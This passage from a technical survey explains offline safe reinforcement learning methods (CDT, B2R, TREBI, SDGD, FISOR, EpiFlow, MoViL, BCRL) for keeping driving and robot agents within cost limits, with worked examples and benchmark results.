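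The O3SRL paper also compares learning the multiplier with fixing it, using policies trained on DroneCircle with five different fixed multipliers. At a limit of 5, the best safe fixed-multiplier policy earned a reward of 0.47, barely less than O3SRL's 0.49. At a limit of 40, the gap was wider, 0.52 against 0.65. Finding the best fixed multiplier would also have required running all five policies in the environment, which an offline agent cannot do.

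## The case for transformers that are told the limit

Multiplier methods depend on an estimate of the cost the current policy would incur. For a recorded trajectory, the total reward and total cost are already in the data. Some researchers therefore train a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to learn which actions went with each combination of reward and cost. A user who wants to stay within a cost limit of 10 then enters 10 as an input. Training does not require a cost critic, a multiplier or constrained optimisation.

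In 2023, Liu and colleagues argued for transformers that are told the cost limit and presented one, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT). They objected that multiplier methods are affected by errors in cost estimates. They also objected that these methods need a new policy for each limit, because changing the limit during training can make the multiplier unstable.

### The Decision Transformer

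CDT extends the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Decision Transformer* for tasks without a cost limit. The Decision Transformer represents each step of a trajectory as three tokens: the reward still to be earned (the reward-to-go), the state and the action. If a recorded run earned 500 in total and 3 in its first step, its reward-to-go starts at 500 and then drops to 497. The transformer learns to predict each action from the tokens before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. To use the trained model, a user enters the desired total reward as the first reward-to-go.

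This works because knowing how a run ended changes the odds of what the driver did along the way. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, express the ideal result of the training with Bayes' rule. For a requested outcome $z$,

$$P(a \mid s, z) = P(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(z \mid s, a)}{P(z \mid s)},$$

where $s$ stands for everything observed so far and all the probabilities describe the recorded drivers. Suppose 80% of drivers braked before a bend and 20% held the throttle. The requested outcome followed in 10% of the runs with braking and 40% of the runs with throttle. Overall it followed in $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ of runs, and half of those were throttle runs. So the request raises the probability of holding the throttle from 20% to 50%. An ideal model never picks an action that no driver took, although a real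 network can still make errors on unfamiliar inputs.

Chen and colleagues reported that the Decision Transformer matched or beat the leading offline methods of the time on Atari games and simulated robots. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls poor stitching the Decision Transformer's central limitation.

### Adding a cost target

CDT adds a fourth token, the cost-to-go. At each step the transformer receives the last ten steps of reward-to-go, cost-to-go, states and actions, and outputs a bell-shaped distribution over the next action. Training minimises

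$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid o) - \omega\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid o))\big],$$

where $o$ is the input sequence. The first term makes the recorded actions probable. In the second, $H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is, and the weight $\omega$ sets how strongly training discourages the model from becoming too certain.

While the car drives, a simple subtraction keeps the targets up to date:

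$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t, \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t.$$

If the car starts with a reward target of 80 and a cost target of 10, then earns 2 and spends one step outside the lane, the next inputs are 78 and 9. After ten such steps the cost-to-go is zero, and the model should imitate drivers who incurred no further cost. One more step outside the lane makes the cost-to-go negative. Costs in the training data are never negative, so the model has no examples to follow once the car has exceeded its limit. The subtraction also requires the car to measure its reward and cost immediately after every step, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

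The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action. Liu and colleagues argue that a random choice is safer when the model is wrong about an unfamiliar action. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The first two have zero cost, while the third is absent from the data and has a cost of 10. A deterministic policy that wrongly extrapolates from the first two will always choose the third. A policy that chooses in proportion to reward picks it half the time, for an average cost of 5. But the same randomness would add cost in a state where the model had correctly identified the only safe action, so the argument needs experimental support.

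### Conflicting targets

Without a cost limit, a user can set a very high reward target and the model will get as close as it can. With a cost limit, this is risky. Suppose the user requests a reward of 90 and a cost of 10, but the best recorded trajectory within that limit has a reward of 70 and a cost of 8. The model might imitate a trajectory that earned 90 at a cost of 25, or the safe one that earned 70, and nothing in its training favours the safe one.

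CDT resolves the conflict by adding relabelled trajectories to the data before training:

1. Draw a random cost target from the range in the data, here 10.
2. Draw a reward target above anything recorded at that cost, here 90.
3. Find the trajectory with the highest reward among those that cost at most 10. Here it has a reward of 70 and a cost of 8.
4. Copy that trajectory, add 20 to every reward-to-go and 2 to every cost-to-go, and leave its states and actions unchanged.

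The copy starts with targets of 90 for reward and 10 for cost. Where the original had 35 of reward and 3 of cost still to come, the copy's remaining targets are 55 and 5. It ends 20 short of its reward target and 2 under its cost target. After training on enough of these examples, the model accepts less reward to stay within the cost target when it cannot meet both. Liu and colleagues tested this by raising the reward target while holding the cost target fixed. The cost rose past the limit without relabelling but stayed within it with relabelling.

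The strength of the conflict depends on the dataset. Liu and colleagues measure it by subtracting the best recorded reward at or above the limit from the best reward within it. At a limit of 10, the difference was only $-0.005$ of the top reward on CarRun but $-0.281$ on DroneRun, where breaking the limit yields much more reward. When they removed trajectories with high reward and excessive cost from AntRun and DroneRun, the average normalised cost of an ordinary Decision Transformer with no cost token fell from 3.58 to 0.97.

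Lucky runs are a particular problem for relabelling, because it copies the best safe trajectory many times. CDT can choose among several trajectories near the best one, or discard runs whose combination of reward and cost is rare. To test these defences, Liu and colleagues marked up to 2% of the high-cost DroneRun trajectories as low-cost. Choosing among nearby trajectories kept normalised cost between 0.31 and 0.86. Discarding rare runs worked with up to 1.5% of the trajectories mislabelled, but at 2% the normalised cost reached 1.32.

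### CDT's main experiment

Liu and colleagues compared CDT with existing methods on five tasks from BulletSafetyGym: AntRun, CarRun, DroneRun, CarCircle and DroneCircle. They set the cost limit to 10 and averaged each score over three training runs, with 20 episodes per run. CDT used the same settings on every task.

| Method | Average normalised reward | Average normalised cost | Tasks within the limit |
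|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.83 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4 |
| CDT without relabelling | 0.85 | 1.54 | 0 |
| CDT with a deterministic policy | 0.86 | 4.55 | 1 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 0.86 | 4.42 | 0 |
| BC-Safe | 0.71 | 0.39 | 5 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.79 | 2.67 | 0 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.59 | 1.20 | 2 |
| CPQ | 0.76 | 2.84 | 3 |
| COptiDICE | 0.51 | 2.96 | 2 |

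Adding only a cost token to a Decision Transformer did not keep it within the limit on any task. Relabelling made the most consistent difference. Without it, normalised cost exceeded the limit on all five tasks, ranging from 1.35 to 1.89. The benefit of a stochastic policy is harder to judge, because the deterministic version's average cost of 4.55 comes mostly from CarRun, where its cost was 17.53. On the other four tasks it averaged 1.30. The entropy term made little difference.

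BC-Safe was the only other method that stayed within the limit on all five tasks. CDT earned more reward on each, by between 0.02 (CarRun) and 0.31 (DroneRun).

The data also suited CDT, which learns what behaviour goes with each level of reward and cost and so benefits from examples at every level. Liu and colleagues collected the data by training a PID multiplier method in the simulator while gradually raising its cost limit, then thinned the trajectories to cover the range of rewards and costs more evenly. Ordinary driving logs may not cover the whole range.

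CDT's later results were weaker. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison on all 38 DSRL tasks, in which CDT exceeded the limit on 17. The scores are averages over three limits.

### Why the car may not deliver what the user requests

Wachi and colleagues plotted the cost CDT incurred against the cost they had requested. On some tasks it was too high, on others it was needlessly low, and on some it was both, depending on the request. They then proved a theorem about when the two should agree. For a requested pair $z$ of reward and cost, and a policy $\pi_z$ that actually achieves $J(\pi_z)$,

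$$J(\pi_z) - z \approx \frac{T^2}{\sqrt{n}}\,F(z) + \text{a small bias},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories and $F$ is a smooth random function. More data shrink the first error term, but for 200 steps and 625 trajectories the factor in front of $F$ is still 1,600. The theorem is more useful for describing the error than for limiting it.

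Its assumptions help to explain CDT's failures. The data must include outcomes close to the requested reward and cost, and the infeasible requests that relabelling addresses break this condition. The environment must also be nearly deterministic. Suppose half the recorded drivers who went straight through a blind junction had no cost, and the other half met traffic and had a cost of 20. Drivers who stopped first never had any cost but earned less reward. A request for high reward and zero cost then matches only the drivers who went straight through and were lucky. The model learns to go straight through too, but it meets traffic half the time, so its average cost is 10. More data would not correct this error, because the model has already learned exactly what those drivers did.

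### Treating the limit as a boundary

Su and colleagues object that CDT treats the cost limit as a target to hit, like the reward target, rather than as an upper bound. A policy with a cost of 3 satisfies a limit of 10, but CDT takes both numbers as descriptions of the outcome to reproduce, so a cost target of 10 directs it towards runs that cost about 10. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same objection to training that only matches the tokens.

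Imitating runs with a cost close to the limit has two disadvantages. Such runs may be rare, in which case the model learns from few examples and makes little use of the other safe runs. The policy also has no margin, so a small error puts it over the limit. Relabelling helps only partly, because it copies the best safe runs and leaves the rest with their original costs.

The remedy, Boundary-to-Region supervision or B2R, lets every safe trajectory serve as an example for the same limit:

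1. Discard every trajectory with a total cost above the limit, as BC-Safe does.
2. Add $\kappa - C(\tau)$ to every cost-to-go in each remaining trajectory, so that they all start at $\kappa$.
3. Train a transformer on the result, with an encoding of token positions (rotary embeddings) that represents how far apart two steps are.

For a run with a total cost of 3 under a limit of 10, B2R starts the cost-to-go token at 10 instead of 3. Once the run has incurred 2 units, the original token is 1 and the shifted token is 8. The original token, used in CDT, reveals how much cost the driver is about to incur. The shifted token shows only the limit minus the cost so far, which the agent also knows while driving. The reward tokens stay the same, so a user can still request the more rewarding runs.

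B2R stayed within the cost limit on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks and earned the most reward among safe methods on 20. The table shows average scores for each suite over three cost limits.

| Suite | BC-Safe reward / cost | CDT reward / cost | B2R reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.42 / 0.73 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.62 / 0.50 |
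| MetaDrive | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.62 |

The comparison with BC-Safe is especially informative because both methods train on the same filtered trajectories. B2R earned more reward in every suite at a similar or lower cost, and four times as much in MetaDrive. But B2R also has reward tokens and a memory of recent steps, which BC-Safe lacks, so the shifted cost tokens may not explain the gain. Su and colleagues tested the shift separately on nine tasks. Without it, reward was about the same but cost rose on nearly all of them, often past the limit. Removing the filter also raised cost. Three other ways of aligning the cost tokens, such as multiplying them all by a constant, also worked better than no alignment, but the shift gave the best balance of reward and cost.

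Setting CDT's target cost below the real limit would be a simpler remedy. Su and colleagues tried targets of 70%, 80% and 90% of the limit on four tasks. On CarCircle, the 70% target matched B2R's reward of 0.71 at a slightly lower cost. On a MetaDrive task with medium traffic, however, CDT barely responded to changes in the cost token, and its normalised cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 at every target, compared with 0.63 for B2R.

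B2R exceeded the limit on AntCircle, CarCircle1 and CarCircle2. Su and colleagues attribute this to data in which high reward nearly always comes with high cost. On CarCircle1, B2R's normalised cost was 2.14, higher than CDT's 1.73 and BC-Safe's 1.38. B2R also violated at least one individual limit on a task where its average was acceptable. On a MetaDrive task with light traffic, its normalised cost averaged 0.70 but was 1.08 at a limit of 20.

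B2R discards every unsafe trajectory, so it depends on having enough safe ones. With 20% of the safe trajectories, it still met a cost limit of 10 on BallCircle and DroneCircle, but with 5% its normalised cost was about 2.4 on both. Su and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, but results on the medium-traffic driving task were erratic, with normalised costs of 0.33 at 5% of the data, 2.57 at 20% and 0.09 at 50%.

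Su and colleagues also offer a safety guarantee, but it is weak. It assumes that the model predicts costs accurately and plans to stay below the limit $\kappa$ by a margin related to $\delta$. Even with perfect predictions, the stated bound on the chance of a violation over $T$ steps is $\exp(-\delta^2/(2T))$ when no step costs more than 1. For 200 steps and $\delta = 10$, that is 78%. The proof is also incomplete, because its last step shows only that the total cost stays below $\kappa + \delta/2$, which is 15 when the limit is 10.

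B2R's main results come from a separate model for each limit, so they don't show that one transformer can handle several limits, which was part of the original case for transformers. Su and colleagues also trained a single model on shifted data for limits of 10, 20 and 40, and it did about as well as the separate models on three tasks.

### Choosing the reward target

Someone still has to choose the reward target, usually the highest reward in the dataset, which may come from an unsafe run. *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer* also criticises relying on rules of thumb to set reward targets.

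Wachi and colleagues tune both targets after training by trying them in the real environment, so their method, PLS, is not strictly offline. PLS starts from cautious targets known to be safe and measures the resulting reward and cost. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty range with each prediction, then predicts the results of nearby targets. PLS tries new targets only if even the upper end of the predicted cost range is within the limit. On nine tasks with a limit of 20, CDT with the usual targets exceeded the limit on two, and PLS on none. On AntCircle, PLS reduced normalised cost from 2.23 to 0.77 and reward from 0.47 to 0.41. Both used the same network, so much of CDT's excess cost on these tasks came from the choice of targets.

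*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, October 2026) proposes predicting the reward target from recorded data instead. The method is for tasks with several cost limits, such as one for leaving the lane and another for speeding. For each limit, it trains a separate network on trajectories with high reward and low cost of that kind. Each network predicts an achievable reward and a variance, and CORMA combines the predictions, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If the lane network predicts 80 with a variance of 100 and the speed network predicts 60 with a variance of 25, the combined target centres on 64, provided the two are otherwise weighted equally. Another learned network adjusts the weights as the car drives.

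On ten tasks with two or three limits, CORMA kept every limit, while a version of CDT with a cost token for each limit did so on only one task. CORMA also replaces the transformer with Mamba, a sequence model that needs less computation for long inputs, but without the predicted reward targets, the Mamba version broke at least one limit on six tasks. A version that predicted the target with a single network for all the limits broke at least one limit on all ten.

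## The case for diffusion models

A transformer such as CDT chooses one action at a time, so a small error at one step affects every later step. A diffusion model can generate a whole stretch of driving at once, including both states and actions. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a controlled test in which the error of step-by-step generation grew with the length of the plan, and generating the steps jointly reduced it. Designers can also steer a diffusion model while it generates, so they can choose the cost limit after training.

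Researchers who use diffusion models for safety disagree about the goal. Some plan one stretch of driving at a time and allow cost as long as the total stays within a budget. Others argue that limiting average cost is the wrong goal when a single violation is unacceptable, and try to keep the agent in states from which it can avoid violations altogether.

### From noise to a plan

Training takes a recorded segment $\tau^0$, for example 32 steps of driving, and mixes it with random noise:

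$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\;\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ comes from a standard bell curve, and $\bar\alpha_i$ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level $i$ rises from 1 to $N$. A neural network receives the noisy segment and the noise level, and learns to predict $\epsilon$. Suppose one steering value is 0.8, $\bar\alpha_i$ is 0.25 and the noise is 1.2. The noisy value is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.866 \times 1.2 \approx 1.44$. If the network correctly predicts 1.2, subtracting $0.866 \times 1.2$ from the noisy value and dividing by 0.5 recovers 0.8.

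To generate a segment, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, drawing each cleaner segment $\tau^{i-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta(\tau^i, i)$ and variance $\Sigma^i$. The network's prediction determines the mean. To make the plan start from the car's current state, the planner overwrites the segment's first state with it after every denoising step. The car carries out the first action or the first few, and the planner plans again from the new state.

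Without guidance, the plans are as reckless as the recorded drivers were. Classifier guidance corrects this with a second model that scores segments. If $h(\tau)$ is high for desirable segments, the sampler shifts each mean in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(\tau^i,i) + \Sigma^i g,\; \Sigma^i\big), \qquad g = \nabla \log h(\tau^i).$$

For example, if the mean for one throttle value is 0.6, its variance is 0.04 and the gradient is $-5$, the new mean is 0.4. The scoring model has to evaluate segments that are still mostly noise, which is difficult.

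Classifier-free guidance has no scoring model. The denoising network itself takes the desired property $y$ as an input, and training sometimes leaves that input blank ($\varnothing$), so the same network learns to predict the noise with and without it. Generation then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i, \varnothing).$$

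If the predictions are 0.5 with the condition and 0.3 without it, a weight of $w = 2$ gives 0.9. A weight of zero leaves the conditional prediction unchanged.

### Planning within a budget

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TREBI, which applies diffusion planning to problems with cost limits. It is designed to serve many budgets with one model, because advertisers on a bidding platform each set their own and retraining a policy for every budget is impractical. It is also meant to keep every trajectory within the limit, whereas the CMDP constrains only the average cost across trajectories.

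Their starting point is a distribution over trajectories instead of a policy. It should earn as much reward as possible, put no probability on trajectories above the limit, and stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of the recorded distribution $p_\beta$, measured by KL divergence. Lin and colleagues proved that the best such distribution is

$$q^*(\tau) = \begin{cases} p_\beta(\tau)\,e^{\alpha R(\tau)}/Z & \text{if } C(\tau) \le \kappa,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

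where $\alpha$ sets the preference for reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose half the recorded segments have a cost of 4 and a reward of 1, 30% have a cost of 9 and a reward of 2, and 20% have a cost of 16 and a reward of 4. Under a limit of 10 with $\alpha = 1$, the last group disappears and the share of the middle group rises from 30% to 62%.

The theorem requires that at least a fraction $e^{-\epsilon}$ of the recorded behaviour be within the limit. Haroon and Fleming found that 11.4% of trajectories on CarCircle are within it, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 2.2 there. The planner therefore has to move further from the recorded distribution when safe data is scarcer.

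A hard cut-off at the limit has no usable gradient, so TREBI replaces it with a penalty of $n$ for each unit of cost above the limit. The gradient that guides the sampler becomes

$$g = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\nabla R(\tau^i) & \text{if } C(\tau^i) \le \kappa,\\ \alpha\,\big(\nabla R(\tau^i) - n\,\nabla C(\tau^i)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

While a plan's estimated cost is within the budget, guidance steers the plan only toward higher reward. Once the estimate exceeds the budget, guidance also steers it toward lower cost. After each executed step, the planner subtracts the step's cost $c_t$ from the budget $z_t$ and divides the result by the discount factor, so $z_{t+1} = (z_t - c_t)/\gamma$. For example, if the budget is 10, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step outside the lane has a cost of 1, the next plan's budget is $9/0.99 \approx 9.1$.

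TREBI has no dual update, and Lin and colleagues present it as free of multipliers, but someone still has to choose $n$, the weight on cost. On Pendulum, a small control task, raising $n$ from low values improved both safety and reward, but at 10,000 both got worse because the guidance was no longer smooth. TREBI is therefore partly a penalty method, although it applies the penalty while generating a plan rather than while training a policy.

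The claim that every trajectory stays within the cost limit applies to plans, and real episodes can differ from them. Lin and colleagues bound the excess cost by a sum over steps, with each term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times that state and action appear in the data. Plans can also depend on luck. In driving, a trajectory planner generates the surrounding traffic as well as the car's own actions, so it can favour plans in which a blind junction happens to be empty. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation matches the real problem exactly only when the environment is deterministic. Staying close to the data limits this error but does not remove it.

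Lin and colleagues also tested TREBI on a live advertising platform for ten days, with about 486 million bids from 29,660 advertisers. The task was to maximise advertisers' total payments while keeping each one's return on investment above a target. TREBI missed the target in 14.69% of trajectories, compared with 22.94% for BCQ-Lag, and its total payments were 7.15% higher. BCQ-Lag was at a disadvantage because they could train it for only one average budget, while real budgets ranged from 20 to about 2,000. A fairer comparison is with BCORLE($\lambda$), a multiplier method that can handle different budgets. It missed the target in 18.66% of trajectories and raised payments by 1.55%. TREBI did better than both, but it still violated the constraint in about one trajectory in seven, although in theory no trajectory should violate it.

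### Making the limit a condition

TREBI's guidance depends on an estimate of what a partly denoised plan will cost. If the estimate is too low, an unsafe plan can go unpenalized. The May 2026 SDGD paper reports that such estimates had a low and unstable correlation with the true total cost on several DSRL tasks. Its method, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion, therefore avoids cost gradients.

SDGD aims at the same distribution as TREBI, which the paper writes as a product of three factors:

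$$p^*(\tau \mid \kappa) \;\propto\; p_\beta(\tau)\;\cdot\;\mathbb{1}[C(\tau)\le\kappa]\;\cdot\;e^{\alpha R(\tau)} .$$

The data prior $p_\beta$ keeps plans realistic, the indicator removes those above the cost limit, and the exponential favours high reward among the rest. To sample from this product, a diffusion model needs the gradient of its logarithm, called the score, which shows how to change a segment to make it more probable. The reward factor contributes $\alpha\nabla R$, which gives a useful direction everywhere. The indicator's logarithm is zero for every plan within the limit and minus infinity for every plan above it, so it provides no direction for bringing a plan with a cost of 12 down to a limit of 10.

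SDGD therefore handles the two factors differently. The limit enters as a condition through classifier-free guidance, and the reward enters as a gradient:

$$\text{score} = (1+w)\,s_\theta(\tau^i,i,\kappa) - w\,s_\theta(\tau^i,i,\varnothing) + \alpha\,\nabla R_\phi(\tau^i).$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the score, obtained by negating and rescaling the denoising network's noise prediction, and $R_\phi$ is a learned reward predictor. The conditional score should represent all trajectories with a cost of at most $\kappa$. A recorded run with a cost of 3 can then serve as an example for a limit of 10, which answers the objection Su and colleagues made to CDT.

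But the reward gradient can undo this work. If the fastest recorded drivers cut corners, the predictor learns to associate corner-cutting with reward, and its gradient pushes safe plans towards the edge of the lane. SDGD counters this by relabelling the trajectories that train the reward predictor:

1. Choose $f$, the number of planned steps the car will carry out before replanning.
2. Mark every trajectory that incurs any cost in its first $f$ steps.
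3. Subtract a large constant from the total reward of each marked trajectory, and leave the others unchanged.

The penalty constant is large enough that every marked trajectory ranks below every unmarked one. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, 32-step plans and $\gamma = 0.99$, it must exceed 27.5. Costs later in the plan are not penalized because the next plan can still avoid them.

In the paper's tests, stronger reward guidance pushed cost above the limit only without relabelling. The accompanying theorem shows that relabelling lowers cost compared with raw reward guidance, under an approximation and an assumption about how the gradients align, but not that cost falls below the limit. The relabelling rule also does not depend on the size of the limit. A car allowed ten steps outside its lane still gets a reward signal that rates even one such step at the start of the plan as worse than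 anything else. This may reduce reward when limits are generous.

The paper compares SDGD, which conditions on cost and uses gradients to guide reward, with a version that swaps the two methods, to test whether this choice matters. The table shows results for four of the five tasks at a cost limit of 10.

| Task | Normalised cost, swapped roles | Normalised cost, SDGD | Reward, swapped roles | Reward, SDGD |
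|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopperVelocity | 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| CarRun | 3.84 | 0.03 | 2.18 | 0.97 |
| CarButton1 | 2.01 | 0.63 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| CarButton2 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

The swapped version exceeded the limit on all four, and on DroneRun. The clearest support comes from HopperVelocity, where SDGD earned more reward at a much lower cost. On the two Button tasks, SDGD was safe but accomplished almost nothing, with rewards slightly below those of the worst recorded run. The test also changes two things at once. On CarRun, the swapped version's reward was more than twice that of the best recorded run, so conditioning on high reward, rather than the cost gradient, may have caused the violations there.

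SDGD stayed within the cost limit on 36 of the 38 DSRL tasks, so its way of dividing the roles works well in practice. However, its criterion was still average cost.

### Staying where safety is still possible

Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026) object in *EpiFlow* to limits on expected cost because such limits permit violations by design. That may be acceptable when a violation means stepping outside the lane, but not when it means hitting a pedestrian. The alternative is to constrain every state the agent visits.

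Checking only the current state is not enough. A car that enters a bend too fast is still in its lane, but no steering will keep it there. The feasible region excludes such states. Its boundary comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can be kept in or driven to. Let $h(s)$ be positive when state $s$ violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. The value that matters is the worst moment on the best available path:

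$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t}\; h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

If $V_h^*(s) \le 0$, some policy starting from $s$ avoids every future violation, so $s$ is feasible. Unlike a cost critic, which adds up future costs, $V_h^*$ depends only on the worst one. It also describes the best possible policy rather than the one being trained, so a designer can learn it once, before training any policy.

Exact calculation requires known dynamics and a grid over all states, which becomes impractical beyond a few dimensions. FISOR, which Zheng, Li and colleagues published in 2024, estimates the region from recorded data instead. According to Keswani and colleagues, who build on it, the method works roughly as follows:

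1. Set $h(s)$ to 25 in recorded states with a cost and to $-1$ in all others.
2. Train a hazard critic $Q_h$ towards the target $(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\big(h(s),\, V_h(s')\big)$.
3. Train a reward critic separately.
4. Train a policy that pursues reward in feasible states and tries to reduce future violations in infeasible ones.

The policy in the fourth step is a diffusion model that generates a single action rather than a plan. It learns by imitating recorded actions, giving more weight to those with better scores from the relevant critic. FISOR has only one objective in each state, so it needs no multiplier to balance reward against safety.

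In the second step, $V_h(s')$ should be the hazard of the best action in $s'$. To avoid relying on estimates for unrecorded actions, FISOR uses expectile regression, which takes an average over recorded actions, weighted towards the lowest hazards. The weighting must be strong. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state lead to a hazard of $-1$ and half to 25. If hazards below the average get nine times the weight of those above it, the average is 1.6, and FISOR treats the state as infeasible although half the drivers got through safely. If they get 99 times the weight, the average is $-0.74$ and the state counts as feasible.

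### One value for reward and safety

Tayal and colleagues say that offline methods built on reachability, including FISOR, usually learn safety and reward separately and combine them with a switching rule, which often sacrifices reward. Their method, EpiFlow, published in February 2026, asks how much reward an agent can earn from a given state without ever violating the constraint. It adds a reward target $z$ to the state and learns

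$$\hat V(s,z) = \max_{\pi}\, \min\Big\{\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t - z,\;\; \min_{t}\,\gamma^t \ell(s_t)\Big\},$$

where $\ell$ is a safety margin that turns negative in a violation. The value is non-negative only if a single policy can both earn at least $z$ and stay safe throughout. Suppose the fastest line through the bend would earn 90 but leaves the lane, and the best safe line earns 70. Then $\hat V$ is non-negative at $z = 60$ and negative at $z = 80$, and a binary search finds the boundary at 70. This number plays the same part as a transformer's reward target, but EpiFlow calculates it for each state, and it can never call for reward that only unsafe driving could earn.

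The recursion for learning $\hat V$ from data has exactly the same form as the recursion for safety alone, so a network can fit it without using the target $z$. Tayal and colleagues prevent this by also learning the best reward $V_r(s)$ and the best safety margin $V_s(s)$ separately, and penalising any estimate of $\hat V$ above $\min\{V_r(s) - z,\, V_s(s)\}$. Because $V_r(s) - z$ falls as $z$ rises, the penalty forces the network's estimate to depend on $z$.

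EpiFlow replaces diffusion with flow matching, a related method that learns a velocity field from noise to data. Training draws a noise value $\eta$ and a recorded action $a$, picks a point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict the velocity $a - \eta$ there. If the noise is $-0.4$ and the action is 0.8, the halfway point is 0.2 and the velocity is 1.2. A second network then learns to produce an action in one pass, staying close to the flow model's actions while raising the learned value at the highest safe target.

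Tayal and colleagues report that EpiFlow achieves competitive rewards and near-zero violations in boat navigation and in tasks from SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym. These results fall short of the hard guarantee in the formulation. The theory assumes a deterministic environment and exact values, but EpiFlow uses learned estimates of those values. In a state where no target appears feasible, the policy uses the lowest target and tries to return to safety.

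### Checking each action before taking it

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, November 2026) criticises how FISOR draws the boundary of the feasible region. FISOR discounts future hazards, so a value of zero no longer exactly separates feasible from infeasible states. With $h$ equal to $-1$ or 25 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an unavoidable violation more than 324 steps away has a negative value, so FISOR treats the state as feasible. Episodes in many DSRL tasks can run to 1,000 steps.

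Their method, MoViL, avoids discounting by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. The first set, $K_0$, contains every state without a violation. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the previous set:

$$K_{k+1} = K_k \cap \{s : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } K_k\}.$$

After ten rounds, the set contains the states from which the car can stay safe for ten more steps. The sets can only shrink, and under mild conditions they converge to the feasible region. MoViL trains one classifier per round on recorded data. A recorded step is a positive example if it involves no violation and its next state is in the previous set.

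A state wrongly removed in one round never returns, and its absence can cause further wrong removals. MoViL therefore keeps any recorded state that was followed by $k$ steps without a violation. It keeps other states only if it estimates at least a 10% chance that the recorded drivers' next step would be safe. A state with a valid but rarely used escape can fall below that threshold.

Wang and Zhang checked the result on a problem small enough to solve numerically, a car moving at constant speed around a circular obstacle. MoViL wrongly rejected 0.62% of safe states and wrongly accepted 0.42% of unsafe ones. FISOR accepted no unsafe states but rejected 5.52% of safe ones. Wang and Zhang attribute FISOR's false rejections to its zero threshold, but its lopsided average over recorded actions is a more likely cause. Discounting alone would instead make FISOR wrongly accept unsafe states, because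 it makes distant hazards look smaller.

At deployment, MoViL checks each proposed action before the agent takes it. The proposals come from a policy trained by ordinary behavior cloning on the highest-reward fifth of the trajectories within the cost limit. If a classifier scores the action at least 0.99, the agent takes it. Otherwise, MoViL adds nine random variations of the action and picks the one of the ten with the lowest predicted cost. It does not run the classifier on that choice again, so the chosen action may also score below 0.99.

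MoViL intervenes only when a yes-or-no check finds it necessary. On eight Bullet tasks, it earned much more reward than always picking the action with the lowest predicted cost and, surprisingly, also had a lower cost. The cloned policy alone earned the most reward, but its cost came close to the limit. Across 17 tasks with a cost limit of 10, MoViL's average cost was below half a unit per episode. MoViL does not use a diffusion model, which suggests that much of the safety in this line of work comes from knowing the feasible region rather than from how the policy generates actions.

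### Feasible regions for limits above zero

Sometimes a strict ban on violations is impractical. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (March 2026) includes a test on recorded ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, with a cost for each time step a ship spends within 555 metres of another vessel. In the congested scenarios chosen for the test, the real captains were that close 30% of the time. One rival method reduced this to 11%, but its ships never reached their destination. The paper's own method, BCRL, reduced it to 26%, and its ships arrived in 88% of runs.

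BCRL extends the feasible region to such cases by replacing the worst violation with the lowest achievable total cost. Let $V_C^*(s)$ be the smallest expected future cost from state $s$ under any policy, and let $Q_C^*(s,a)$ be the smallest expected future cost after taking action $a$ in that state. With a remaining budget $\delta$, a state is feasible if $V_C^*(s) \le \delta$, and an action is allowed if $Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta$. At $\delta = 0$, this is the original idea of avoiding all future violations. At $\delta = 6$, the car may enter a bend if the smallest expected future cost of doing so is 5, but not if it is 8.

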